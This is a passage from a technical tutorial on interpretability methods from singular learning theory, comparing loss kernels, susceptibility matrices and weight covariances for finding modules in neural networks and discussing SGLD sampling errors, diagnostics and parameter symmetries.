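The entries of Σ are responses too. If we add a term $-(f/t)\,w_j$ to the loss, which pushes on weight $j$ alone, the average of $w_i$ changes at the rate $\Sigma_{ij}$ as $f$ grows. But no ordinary change to the dataset pushes on exactly one weight. A good reason to study responses to changes in the data instead is that we could actually make those changes.

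### Input against input

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the kernel as

$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_z(w),\,\ell_{z'}(w)\big]$$

and usually convert it to a correlation, $R$. Its size depends on the number of inputs, not the number of weights. For 10,000 images, it has about 50 million distinct entries. A block is a set of inputs whose losses rise and fall together as the weights vary. By the identity above, a positive entry also means that giving $z$ extra weight in training would lower the average loss on $z'$.

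Adam and colleagues prove that the kernel is zero between two tasks that use separate weights. If the inputs of task A depend only on the weights $w_A$, and the inputs of task B only on $w_B$, the total loss is a sum $L_A(w_A)+L_B(w_B)$. The local posterior is then a product of two distributions, so the losses on the two tasks are independent. The proof holds even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped, but it requires each input to depend on only one of the two sets of weights. It therefore doesn't apply to the two-mechanism network of the last section, where every input passes through both mechanisms. Adam and colleagues suspect that real networks seldom keep mechanisms in disjoint weights, and that separating the mechanisms may require a change of coordinates.

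A kernel entry near zero doesn't mean that two inputs use different weights. In the chain, the two kinds of input share the weight $b$, but their losses are almost uncorrelated. When $b$ rises, $a$ and $c$ can both fall to compensate, so neither loss changes.

The kernel has a simple relation to Σ. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on input $i$ at the trained weights. For a small displacement $\delta$, that loss changes by about $g_i^{\top}\delta$, and since constants don't affect a covariance,

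$$K_{ij}\;\approx\;\mathrm{Cov}\big[g_i^{\top}\delta,\;g_j^{\top}\delta\big]=g_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,g_j$$

To first order, the kernel therefore depends on Σ only through the gradients. Its fifty million numbers can't determine the 4.5 trillion in Σ, and it omits any movement of the weights that leaves every input's loss unchanged.

The weights of the network with output $a+b$ have a correlation of −0.990. If half the training targets are 3 and half are 1, the best output is still 2 and Σ is the same as before. The gradient is $(-1,-1)$ for an input with target 3 and $(1,1)$ for one with target 1. The kernel is then about +0.01 for two inputs with the same target and −0.01 for two with different targets, because the covariance of −0.50 between $a$ and $b$ almost exactly cancels their variances. A network with a single weight, trained to the same targets, would have nearly the same kernel, so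 one can't tell from the kernel that the first network has two weights or that they compensate for each other.

The same example shows that a block needn't correspond to a mechanism. The inputs form two perfect blocks by target, although the same two weights produce the output for all of them. Adam and colleagues measure the distance between inputs as $1-R$, so inputs with different targets would be about 2 apart, farther than uncorrelated inputs, which would be 1 apart.

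If the network fits an input perfectly, the gradient of the loss on that input is usually zero, so the first-order formula gives a covariance of zero. The covariance then comes from the curvature of the individual losses. For a Gaussian posterior it is $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H_i\Sigma H_j\Sigma)$, where $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on input $i$ alone and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This happens in the chain, but mostly not in language models, because the next token is uncertain and the gradients of single inputs are nonzero even where their average is zero.

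A loss kernel contains no components, so it can't locate anything in the network. Adam and colleagues present it as a way to find related behaviours and suggest hypotheses, which other methods would have to test.

### Component against input

To connect data with places in the network, Baker and colleagues divide the weights into those inside a component $C$ and all the others, which they call $u$. They define the component loss as

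$$\phi_C(w)=\delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a Dirac delta, which is zero unless every weight outside $C$ has its trained value, so averaging the component loss means averaging over the weights of $C$ alone. This average measures how much random changes to $C$ raise the loss while the rest of the network stays fixed. Multiplied by $t$, it estimates the local learning coefficient of the component, so the susceptibility describes how that coefficient would change with the data.

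The entry for component $C$ and input $z$ is

$$\chi_{C,z}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_z-L\big]$$

The matrix has one row per component and one column per input. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed one with 780,000 columns, each for one token in its context, and a row for every attention head of the language model Pythia-14M. (They write it the other way round.)

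Baker and colleagues read a negative entry as expression. For example, if random changes to an induction head tend to raise the overall loss, and the same changes raise the loss on the final "c" of "a b c a b c", the head presumably helps to predict that "c". They read a positive entry as suppression. In that case, changes that harm the model overall make the "c" more probable, so the intact head presumably makes it less probable, perhaps by favouring another token.

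The readings need a correction, because zero in this matrix stands for the average input. The chain has the following susceptibilities:

| Component | Inputs with loss $\ell_1$ | Inputs with loss $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −0.00007 | +0.00007 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | +0.00007 | −0.00007 |

Under a literal reading of the signs, $a$ expresses inputs of the first kind and suppresses those of the second, even though $a$ doesn't occur in $\ell_2$. Its entry for the second kind is positive only because the formula subtracts $L$, and changes to $a$ raise $L$. The entry for $b$, which every input needs equally, is zero. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over all tokens before interpreting the signs, but that again places zero at the average token. A positive entry can therefore mean either suppression or a lack of involvement. Distinguishing them would require the covariance of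 $\phi_C$ with $\ell_z$ itself. Baker and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison with the usual measure of suppression, a part's direct effect on the output scores, and found no simple relation.

It is also unclear which features of the loss the entries reflect. The gradient of the component loss is zero at the trained weights, so the first-order formula gives zero here too. Elliott and Murfet derive the next term for the excess loss of the whole network. One part of it depends on the curvature of the loss on $z$, and another on the third derivatives of $L$. They argue that only the third-derivative part carries structural information, and they take the structured susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of third derivatives. The chain suggests otherwise for single components, because its matrix separates $a$ from $c$ perfectly even though its loss has no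 third derivatives.

### Similar responses and joint movement

Since the component loss holds everything outside $C$ fixed, a susceptibility shouldn't contain any joint movement of two components. The formula that Baker and colleagues implement is slightly more complicated than the definition, because it uses two sets of samples. In one, only the weights of $C$ move, and in the other all weights move. Write $k=L-L(w^*)$ for the excess loss and $f_z=\ell_z-L$, and let the subscripts $C$ and "all" say which samples an average uses. The estimate is

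$$\hat\chi_{C,z}=-\langle k\,f_z\rangle_C+\langle k\rangle_C\,\langle f_z\rangle_{\text{all}}$$

which one can rearrange as

$$\hat\chi_{C,z}=-\mathrm{Cov}_C[k,f_z]+\langle k\rangle_C\big(\langle f_z\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle f_z\rangle_C\big)$$

The covariance comes entirely from samples in which nothing outside $C$ moves. The samples in which everything moves contribute only the average $\langle f_z\rangle_{\text{all}}$. Joint movements can affect this average, but each input has just one average, shared by every component, so we can't tell from it which components moved together.

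Grouping components by their susceptibilities therefore means grouping them by the similarity of their rows. Components with similar rows need not fluctuate together, or vice versa. In the chain, $a$ and $c$ fluctuate together but have opposite rows. In a network with two separate outputs, $ax$ and $bx$, both trained to equal $x$, the weights $a$ and $b$ are independent under the local posterior because no term in the loss contains both. But both matter more when $x$ is large, and their rows are identical. Similarly, two heads that do unrelated jobs on computer code could look like one module because both matter more on code.

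This method also misses perfect backups. In the network with output $a+b-ab$, neither weight affects the loss on its own, so both component losses and both rows are zero.

The component losses of A and B can't be correlated directly, because a sample would have to fix every weight outside A and every weight outside B, which leaves nothing free to move. Measuring how the two components move together requires samples in which both move, and the corresponding block of Σ.

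The average $\langle f_z\rangle_{\text{all}}$ adds the same pattern to every row, in proportion to $\langle k\rangle_C$, which can make components look more alike than they are. Before looking for groups, Gordon and colleagues rescale each component's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then subtract from each input its mean over all components. The subtraction should remove most of the shared pattern. The rescaling solves a different problem. Elliott and Murfet point out that the estimate leaves out a factor that depends on the component but not on the input. The raw sizes of two rows are therefore not comparable, and the matrix can't show which component responds most strongly overall.

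A block in the susceptibility matrix is a set of components that respond in a particular way to a set of inputs. The rest of the matrix needn't be zero, even for a cleanly modular system. Elliott and Murfet mention a result that if a noisy Turing machine consists of a controller and two subroutines for different classes of symbol, the off-diagonal blocks of the centred matrix have rank at most two. This makes their structure very simple but doesn't require them to be zero.

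One can also group the columns, which gives sets of inputs instead of components. Gordon and colleagues do this, and argue that two tokens have similar columns if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. Similar columns don't prove similar reasons, though, because a model that hasn't learned to distinguish two patterns will respond to them alike. These clusters are evidence about what the model distinguishes, and only indirectly about which parts work together.

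Not every study of susceptibilities involves components. *Patterning in Practice*, which is about models that score the answers of language models, takes $\phi$ to be the loss on part of a benchmark, and Hitchcock and colleagues also use the loss on a dataset. Apart from the subtraction of $L$, such susceptibilities are averages of loss-kernel entries with the sign reversed.

| Question | What to use | Main caution |
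|---|---|---|
| Do the weights of two components move together? | Their block of Σ, from samples in which all weights move | The link may run through a third component |
| Is there a direct link between them? | The precision matrix | Correlated inputs can produce a link |
| Do two components respond to the same kinds of data? | Two rows of the susceptibility matrix | Similar rows don't imply joint movement |
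| Which inputs does a component help to predict? | One row of the susceptibility matrix | Zero means average, not uninvolved |
| Which inputs get similar responses across the network? | Columns of the susceptibility matrix | The model may have failed to distinguish them |
| Do two inputs depend on the same changes in the weights? | The loss kernel | Inputs that share weights can have a covariance near zero |
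| Would more data of one kind lower the loss on another? | The loss kernel, averaged over each kind | Valid only for small changes, and for the local posterior |
| Are two components perfect backups for each other? | None of these; estimate their joint local learning coefficient or ablate both | Each looks irrelevant while the other is intact |

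## Drawing the samples

The small examples so far had exact formulas or could be integrated numerically. For a network with millions of weights, researchers have to draw samples from the local posterior. They usually use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Errors in the samples carry over into the loss kernel, the susceptibility matrix and Σ, and some of these errors resemble modules.

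### The SGLD update

SGLD starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and repeats four operations, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give as pseudocode:

1. Draw a random batch of $m$ training examples and compute the gradient $g_k$ of their average loss at the current weights $w_k$.
2. Multiply the gradient by $t$ and add $\gamma(w_k-w^*)$, the pull towards the trained weights.
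3. Move the weights against this sum, by $\eta/2$ times its size, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance $\eta$ to every weight.

As a formula, with $\xi_k$ for standard Gaussian noise,

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(t\,g_k+\gamma\,(w_k-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_k$$

The noise keeps the weights from settling at a minimum. With noise of this size, in well-behaved cases, a long chain of small steps visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the local posterior.

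If the loss is quadratic, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\kappa/2$, where $\kappa=t\lambda+\gamma$, and then adds noise. The influence of an earlier position therefore fades over about $2/(\eta\kappa)$ steps. The correct variance is $1/\kappa$, and the chain's long-run variance is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\eta\kappa/4)$. The chain diverges if $\eta\kappa$ reaches 4, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the step size. The direction with the lowest curvature determines how long the chain has to run.

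In the network with output $a+b$, with $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$ as before, $\kappa$ is 201 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. At $\eta=0.002$ the steep variance is 11% too large. The chain takes about 5 steps to lose most of its correlation with its earlier position in the steep direction, and about 1,000 in the flat one. After 200 steps from $w^*$, the flat variance is only a third of its final value, and the covariance between $a$ and $b$ is −0.16 instead of −0.50. Raising $t$ or lowering $\gamma$ increases the ratio between the two values of $\kappa$ and makes sampling slower.

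A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but takes more compute per step. Researchers often discard the early part of a chain, the burn-in, because samples near the starting point understate the spread. They also run several chains with different noise, typically four or eight according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). If the chains give different results, they have not run long enough. Similar results are weaker evidence that they have, because all the chains start at $w^*$ and could have stayed close to it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that convergence proofs for SGLD use a step size that shrinks over time, whereas the pseudocode above keeps it constant.

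Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The most common version, RMSProp, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides $\eta$ by the square root of that average, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps than the others. The rescaling applies to the gradient, the pull and the noise, so the target distribution barely changes. Exact sampling would need an extra term to account for the changing step sizes, but the pseudocode omits it. RMSProp doesn't help when a flat direction mixes several weights. In the $a+b$ network, both weights always have the same gradient and so get the same step size, and sampling remains 201 times slower along the flat direction than along the steep one.

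### Published settings and their cost

For the two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, Baker and colleagues used $\eta=0.001$, $t=30$, $\gamma=300$, batches of 64 and four chains of 200 draws, without preconditioning. For susceptibilities to single tokens, they reduced the draws to 100 and the batch size to 16. By the formulas above, a chain's position in a flat direction loses correlation with its earlier values over about 7 steps, and each weight's standard deviation there is about 0.058. The chain is stable if no direction has a curvature above about 123.

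Other studies have chosen very different values. Hitchcock and colleagues used $\gamma=1$ and a step size of one millionth for models of granular materials. They tried many combinations of settings on several checkpoints and judged them mainly from plots of the loss along the chain. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a search over eight orders of magnitude in $\gamma$, narrowed using networks with known local learning coefficients. The paper uses $\gamma=5000$ because the resulting estimates agreed best with the effects of actually removing training examples. That criterion is sensible, but it means the reported agreement is the best found in the search, not a typical value. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) warn in the documentation of *DevInterp*, the most widely used sampling library, that estimating the local learning coefficient is "more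 of an art than a science".

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of susceptibilities for one checkpoint as

$$m_c\,C\,(T+kF)$$

where $m_c$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of samples (about 100), $T$ the cost of a training step, $F$ the cost of a forward pass and $k$ the number of probe datasets. For all 384 attention heads, they paid around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, two language models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. For the small transformer, ten A100 graphics processors ran for about 20 hours each to cover 29 checkpoints, and the single-token version took 50 hours on each of sixteen. The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues took three hours on four A100s.

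The weight covariance should need fewer sampling runs, because one set of chains in which all weights move covers every pair of components, so the factor $m_c$ disappears. Storage becomes the problem instead, since at four bytes per weight, one sample takes 12 megabytes for the small transformer and 5.6 gigabytes for Pythia-1.4B.

### A benchmark with known answers

Testing a sampler requires a network whose local posterior is understood. Hitchcock and Hoogland use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity between them. Such a network computes the same functions as a single matrix, but its loss has many flat directions, and mathematicians have worked out its local learning coefficient exactly. Their benchmark estimates this coefficient from samples and compares it with the true value.

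Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, using 100 learning problems. They ran each chain for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. All five samplers gave accurate averages at some step size, but a considerable share of the plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes that did so. SGLD with RMSProp, and a similar version based on the Adam optimizer, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true coefficients, probably because one step size rarely suits all weights.

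They prefer RMSProp to Adam because RMSProp's failures are obvious. If the step size is too large, RMSProp's estimates become absurdly high or the computation breaks down, whereas Adam's estimates get worse gradually. In a four-layer transformer, where the true values are unknown, RMSProp also gave consistent estimates for an attention head across training, but plain SGLD did not.

The advantage is smaller at 100,000 weights, and it depends on where the sampling starts. The main tests started from the flattest minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test more ordinary minima only in networks of about 10,000 weights. There, RMSProp and Adam systematically overestimated the coefficient while plain SGLD was accurate, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Two samplers that use momentum did best across both kinds of minimum in these small networks.

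No theorem guarantees that this sampling works. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. The loss $w^4$ violates it too. With $t=100$ and $\eta=0.001$, the gradient part of the update takes $w$ to $w-0.2w^3$, which sends $w=4$ to −8.8 and then farther out with each step. Samples near the minimum have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 and would almost never get that far, but this one example doesn't prove the same for networks.

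A more serious gap for finding modules is that the benchmark scores a sampler by the average loss of its samples, and moving along a flat direction doesn't change the loss. In the $a+b$ network, the chain of 200 steps would estimate the local learning coefficient to within about 11%, yet its covariance between the weights would be only a third of the true one. A sampler can therefore do well on the benchmark and still get Σ wrong. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) compares estimated covariances with exact ones, but for linear regression, a much easier problem. There, a sampler that moves the weights on a lattice estimated the variances more accurately than SGLD and needed about half the batch size for similar overall accuracy.

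### Samples that move too far or not far enough

If $\gamma$ is too small, the samples leave the region where the network still behaves like the trained one, and their covariances describe damaged networks. Ji and colleagues measured this in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on a task of closing nested brackets. They called a sample acceptable if its predictions, loss and accuracy stayed within small tolerances and no weight matrix moved by more than half the root mean square of its entries.

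They ran two chains in each of 24 conditions (five single components and the full model, at each of four checkpoints). The "standard" rows below use the default $\gamma$ and $t$ of the *DevInterp* library.

| Setting | Movement relative to typical weight | Acceptable chains | Loss of the sampled full model (trained: 1.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\eta=10^{-5}$ ($t=636$, $\gamma=100$) | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
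| Standard, $\eta=10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Weak pull ($t=1.77$, $\gamma$ from 0.012 to 0.1) | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Strong pull ($\gamma=10^6$, $\eta=10^{-7}$) | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With the weak pull, the sampled networks were hardly better than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.83. The chains took at most 210 steps, and the pull had almost no effect in so few steps.

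The movement under standard settings was also nearly pure noise. With no loss, the spread after $S$ steps would be about $\sqrt{(1-e^{-\eta\gamma S})/\gamma}$. For 160 steps, this predicts that the larger step size moves the weights 2.32 times as far as the smaller one, which matches the measured ratio. Running the chains longer would make the problem worse, because at $\eta=10^{-5}$ they had covered less than half the distance that $\gamma=100$ allows.

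Checking the loss alone would not have revealed the problem. At the smaller step size, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 because the gradient was in effect training the model further on the bracket task, but the predictions changed by far more than the tolerance. The estimated local learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, which is impossible at a true minimum.

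If $\gamma$ is too large, the samples stay close but reflect only the pull. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the movement to 5% of a typical weight takes a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, at which the loss gradient is negligible compared with the pull. For large $\gamma$, the formula for Σ gives two weights with cross-curvature $H_{ab}$ a correlation of about $-tH_{ab}/\gamma$. With this $\gamma$, $t=636$ and $H_{ab}=1$, the correlation is about −0.0009, and it would take more than a million independent draws for its size to exceed one standard error.

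Raising $t$ along with $\gamma$ doesn't fully solve this, because it leaves little room between samples that the loss barely affects and samples that are unreliable. Ji and colleagues tried it on seven components. They measured each weight relative to its typical size and sampled with a more careful method, which uses exact gradients and rejects some moves to correct for the step size. In these units, the loss begins to limit the movement noticeably when $t/\gamma$ is around 100. Keeping the spread to 5% requires $\gamma=400$, so $t$ has to be at least 40,000. But most of the sampler's failures occurred at $t=100{,}000$ and above, where the steep directions require tiny steps and the flat ones take too long to explore.

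They had more success drawing directly from the Gaussian approximation, without a chain. At $t/\gamma=10{,}000$ every draw was acceptable, and the loss's departures from a quadratic typically changed the estimated local learning coefficient by only 0.03%. So within the region where one component's changes preserve the predictions, its samples add almost no information beyond its Fisher matrix. That weakens the case for sampling, at least for single components of this model.

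Baker and colleagues' small transformer may not have the same problem. Their settings let each weight move by about 0.058, which is small compared with a weight of 0.5 but large compared with one of 0.02. There may also be no range of $\gamma$ over which the results are stable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that one fixed model's estimated local learning coefficient kept changing with the logarithm of $\gamma$ at every step size tried, and concludes that only estimates made with identical settings are comparable.

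### Correlated draws, noisy gradients and drift

Even with a good $\gamma$, consecutive draws are correlated. At Baker and colleagues' settings, the correlation between successive positions in a flat direction is 0.85. If every step counts as a draw, 800 draws estimate a correlation about as precisely as 130 independent ones would, and two unrelated weights would typically have a sample correlation of about ±0.09 by chance. Among 4.5 trillion pairs, some of these chance correlations would be far larger. A covariance matrix estimated from 800 draws also has no inverse when there are 3 million weights, so computing a precision matrix from it requires further assumptions.

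Small batches also add noise. If $c$ is the variance of single-example gradients in some direction, batch noise adds $\eta t^2c/(4m)$ times as much variance per step as the deliberate noise. For Baker and colleagues this factor is $0.0035c$ with batches of 64 and $0.014c$ with batches of 16, which is probably harmless. At $t=1000$ with the same step size and batches of 16, it would be about $16c$, and the batch noise could dominate. Unlike the deliberate noise, batch noise is correlated between weights, because weights that affect the same inputs have gradients that vary together. In the $a+b$ network it pushes both weights in the same direction, whereas the local posterior makes them move in opposite directions.

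A chain that doesn't start at a minimum can drift downhill while the samples are being recorded, and any two weights that drift steadily will appear correlated even if they are independent. For example, if two independent weights each drift by twice their standard deviation over the recording, their measured correlation is about 0.25 in magnitude. Running more chains doesn't help, because they all drift the same way. In an earlier sweep of Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the loss was still rising during the recorded draws in 90.5% of cases. Discarding the burn-in nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking of components. A longer burn-in reduces the drift, as does measuring the loss against the trained model's own predictions.

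### Approximations that impose blocks

Some methods avoid long chains by assuming a simpler form for the posterior. This is risky when looking for modules, because the assumed form may itself contain blocks.

The Laplace approximation uses the Gaussian formula $\Sigma=(tH+\gamma I)^{-1}$ without sampling. The full Hessian is too large, so practitioners usually simplify it. A diagonal version sets every covariance between different weights to zero. The Kronecker-factored version treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In its usual form, this sets all covariances between layers to zero. A clustering algorithm could then return the layers as modules for any network, and could never join previous-token head 0:4 to induction head 1:6. The direct draws of Ji and colleagues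 don't zero out covariances within a component, because they use the component's whole Fisher matrix through repeated matrix–vector products, without storing it.

Ensembles train several networks from different random starting points. The differences between these networks show which solutions training can reach, not how one solution can vary. An attention head that handles induction in one network may do something else in another, so it makes little sense to correlate weights across networks by their position. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* uses ensembles of five networks for comparison. With so few networks, unrelated weights would also have correlations of about ±0.5 by chance.

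Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a chosen family of distributions. The simplest family makes all weights independent, so it can't show any modules. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* instead fits weights of the form $AB^{\top}$, which covary because they share factors. A plot of the resulting correlations shows clear blocks, while the plot for the independent family shows only a diagonal. The factorisation would produce such blocks even if the network had no functional modules. The paper presents them as an advantage, which they may be for estimating uncertainty.

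### Diagnostics

No single check covers all of these problems. An analyst who wants to interpret a covariance matrix should at least do the following:

1. Plot the loss along every chain. A steady rise means that the chain hasn't settled, and a fall below the trained loss means that $w^*$ isn't a minimum for this data.
2. Measure how far each weight matrix moves relative to its typical entry, and how much the predictions change. The loss can improve while the predictions become very different.
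3. Run a control chain with the same noise but no loss gradient. If its covariances look the same, the samples contain no information about the network.
4. Compare the chains using $\hat R$, which is close to 1 if the variation between chains matches the variation within them, and estimate the number of independent draws. Ji and colleagues required $\hat R$ below 1.01 and more than 400 effective draws. These checks should use the covariances of interest as well as the loss, which is insensitive to flat directions.
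5. Compute the covariances separately from the first and second halves of each chain. Drift usually makes them disagree.
6. Halve the step size and run twice as many steps, then double the batch size. Neither change should alter the result much.
7. Repeat the analysis for several values of $\gamma$ and $t$, and report any groups that appear only at some of them.
8. Test the whole procedure on a small network whose Σ is computable, and on an untrained copy of the network under study. Blocks that also appear in the untrained copy may come from the architecture or the approximation.

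## From a covariance matrix to groups of components

Even with good samples, an analyst has to turn a covariance matrix into a list of groups, such as "0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7". Most of the difficulty comes before running the grouping algorithm, in estimating the covariances, reducing them to one number for each pair of components, and then removing the correlations that any network of the same design would have.

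### Noise in a trillion entries

The weight covariance Σ of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries. With 1,000 independent samples, two unrelated weights typically have a sample correlation of about ±0.03, which is $1/\sqrt{1000}$. This would be harmless for a single pair, but among 500 billion pairs, nearly 800 million would exceed ±0.1 by chance.

Shao and Zhou (2014), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence*, studied the largest of these chance correlations. For $p$ independent variables and $n$ samples it is close to

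$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log p}{n}}$$

as long as extreme values are rare enough. A million weights and 1,000 samples give about 0.23, so an analyst who searches the whole matrix and finds a correlation of 0.2 has found nothing. The number of samples matters much more than the number of weights. A trillion weights would raise the largest chance value only to about 0.33, but the 130 or so effective draws from the small transformer would raise it to about 0.6. *Testing independence with high-dimensional correlated samples* (2017) derives the same limiting distribution for a test that allows for correlated samples, such as the draws from a chain.

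The true correlations may be far smaller than the noise. If the loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ along the unit direction $v_i$, the Gaussian formula for Σ becomes

$$\Sigma=\frac1\gamma\Big(I-\sum_i\frac{t\lambda_i}{t\lambda_i+\gamma}\,v_iv_i^{\top}\Big)$$

The off-diagonal entries of the identity matrix are zero, so all covariance between different weights comes from the directions that the data constrain. Suppose $t$ is much larger than $\gamma$, and the data constrain 10,000 directions in a network of a million weights, with each direction spread evenly over all the weights. A typical correlation is then about 0.0001, and measuring one would take around 100 million samples. (The small examples had correlations near 0.99 because the data constrained at least half of their few directions.) Real networks probably have larger correlations than this, since some constraints mainly involve the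 weights of one head.

Shrinkage is a standard remedy for noisy covariances. It replaces the sample covariance $S$ with $(1-s)S+sI/\gamma$, where $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and $I/\gamma$ is the covariance the weights would have if the loss did not constrain them. The result can be inverted to give a precision matrix even when there are fewer samples than weights. But shrinkage multiplies every covariance between different weights by the same factor, so it doesn't help find the strongest links.

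Another remedy is a low-rank estimate, which keeps only a few directions. The leading principal components of the samples, the directions in which they vary most, are a bad choice here because the flat directions have the largest variance, all nearly equal. With 990,000 flat directions and 1,000 samples, the leading components are practically random. Keeping the steepest directions in the formula above would be better, and doesn't require sampling. But a short list of them could miss most of the covariance, because moderately steep directions matter almost as much as the steepest ones. With $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$, the fraction in the formula is 0.99 for a curvature of 1 and still 0.91 for a curvature of 0.1.

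### One number for each pair of components

Pooling all the entries for a pair of components helps much more. If the million weights form sixteen components of 62,500 weights each, the block of Σ for two different components has 3.9 billion entries. The simplest summary is the norm of the block, the square root of the sum of its squared correlations. If the true correlations are about 0.0001, they contribute about 39 to the sum of squares, while noise from 1,000 samples contributes 3.9 million.

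The analyst can avoid this bias by estimating the block twice, from separate chains, and summing the products of matching entries. The two sets of errors are independent, so they cancel on average. About 3,200 samples in total would then reduce the remaining error to the size of the signal, compared with 100 million for a single pair of weights.

An alternative is canonical correlation, the largest correlation between any weighted sum of one component's weights and any weighted sum of the other's. Its main advantage is that linear changes of coordinates within a component don't affect it. However, if the components have more weights than there are samples, some pair of sums always matches perfectly, so the canonical correlation is 1 for any network. One has to reduce each component to a few directions first, and even with twenty directions each and 1,000 samples, unrelated components would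 have a canonical correlation of about 0.28. The measure also detects links that correlations between single weights don't reveal, including unwanted ones. In the earlier network with two mechanisms and correlated inputs, it would be 0.50, although the weights of different mechanisms had correlations of only −0.003.

The summary that needs the least computation uses gains. A gain is a number that multiplies a component's whole output and equals 1 in the trained network. The analyst holds the weights fixed and samples only the gains, so sixteen heads have 120 covariances, and the largest correlation expected by chance with 1,000 samples is about 0.09. The analyst can even compute the 16-by-16 Hessian directly. Setting a gain to zero ablates the component, so gain covariances are the closest of these measures to a removal experiment. But a gain only describes how strongly a head acts. If two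 heads can compensate for each other by changing where they attend, their gains needn't covary.

### Correlations that come from symmetries

Some correlations would remain even with unlimited samples but have nothing to do with what the network learned. They come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the main ones. For example, as with an attention head, the output stays the same if we double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing weights of a neuron with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that part of the flatness of a loss surface therefore comes from how we parameterize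 the network, not from the function it computes.

Attention heads have a larger symmetry. A head compares a query vector $W_Qx_i$ from one position with a key vector $W_Kx_j$ from another. Up to a constant factor, the attention score is

$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^{\top}(W_Kx_j)=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top}W_K$, the inverse transpose of $A$ times $W_K$. The score becomes

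$$(AW_Qx_i)^{\top}(A^{-\top}W_Kx_j)=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}W_Kx_j=s_{ij}$$

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same result for heads with biases, which change in the same way as the weights. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 85 million weights, $A$ is a 64-by-64 matrix, so each head has 4,096 flat directions of this kind. The value and output matrices have a similar freedom, which adds another 4,096 per head, for a total of about 1.2 million flat directions over 144 heads.

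For a small change $A=I+B$, the query matrix changes by $BW_Q$ and the key matrix by $-B^{\top}W_K$. If the entries of $B$ vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, this movement contributes

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[(W_Q)_{ai},(W_K)_{bj}\big]=-\sigma^2\,(W_Q)_{bi}\,(W_K)_{aj}$$

The loss and the data don't appear in this expression, so a network with random weights has these covariances too, and they can be strong. If the query and key matrices are single numbers, the head contains the product $ab$ from the earlier example, with its correlation of −0.99.

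Position encodings can reduce this freedom. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) cites Wang and Wang's complete description of these symmetries, which covers transformers with rotary position encodings. These encodings rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on position, so $A$ must commute with the rotations. If every pair rotates at its own speed, this leaves 64 free directions per head instead of 4,096.

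A symmetry inside one head can't create a false link between heads, but other symmetries can. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves, under full-rank assumptions, that the same $A$ must apply to every query head in the group. These heads would therefore covary in any model with this design and could be mistaken for a module. All components of a transformer also read from and write to one vector, the residual stream. Changing its coordinates, with matching changes to every matrix that uses it, leaves the output the same. Normalisation layers restrict these changes essentially to rotations. This symmetry links all components, but it probably has little effect on any single pair of weights, because each such change involves nearly the whole network.

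Some flat directions that link two heads are not artefacts. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that if two heads in one layer attend in the same way on all the data, part of the value computation can move from one head to the other without changing the output. Those heads covary because of what they have learned, so an analyst would want to keep the link.

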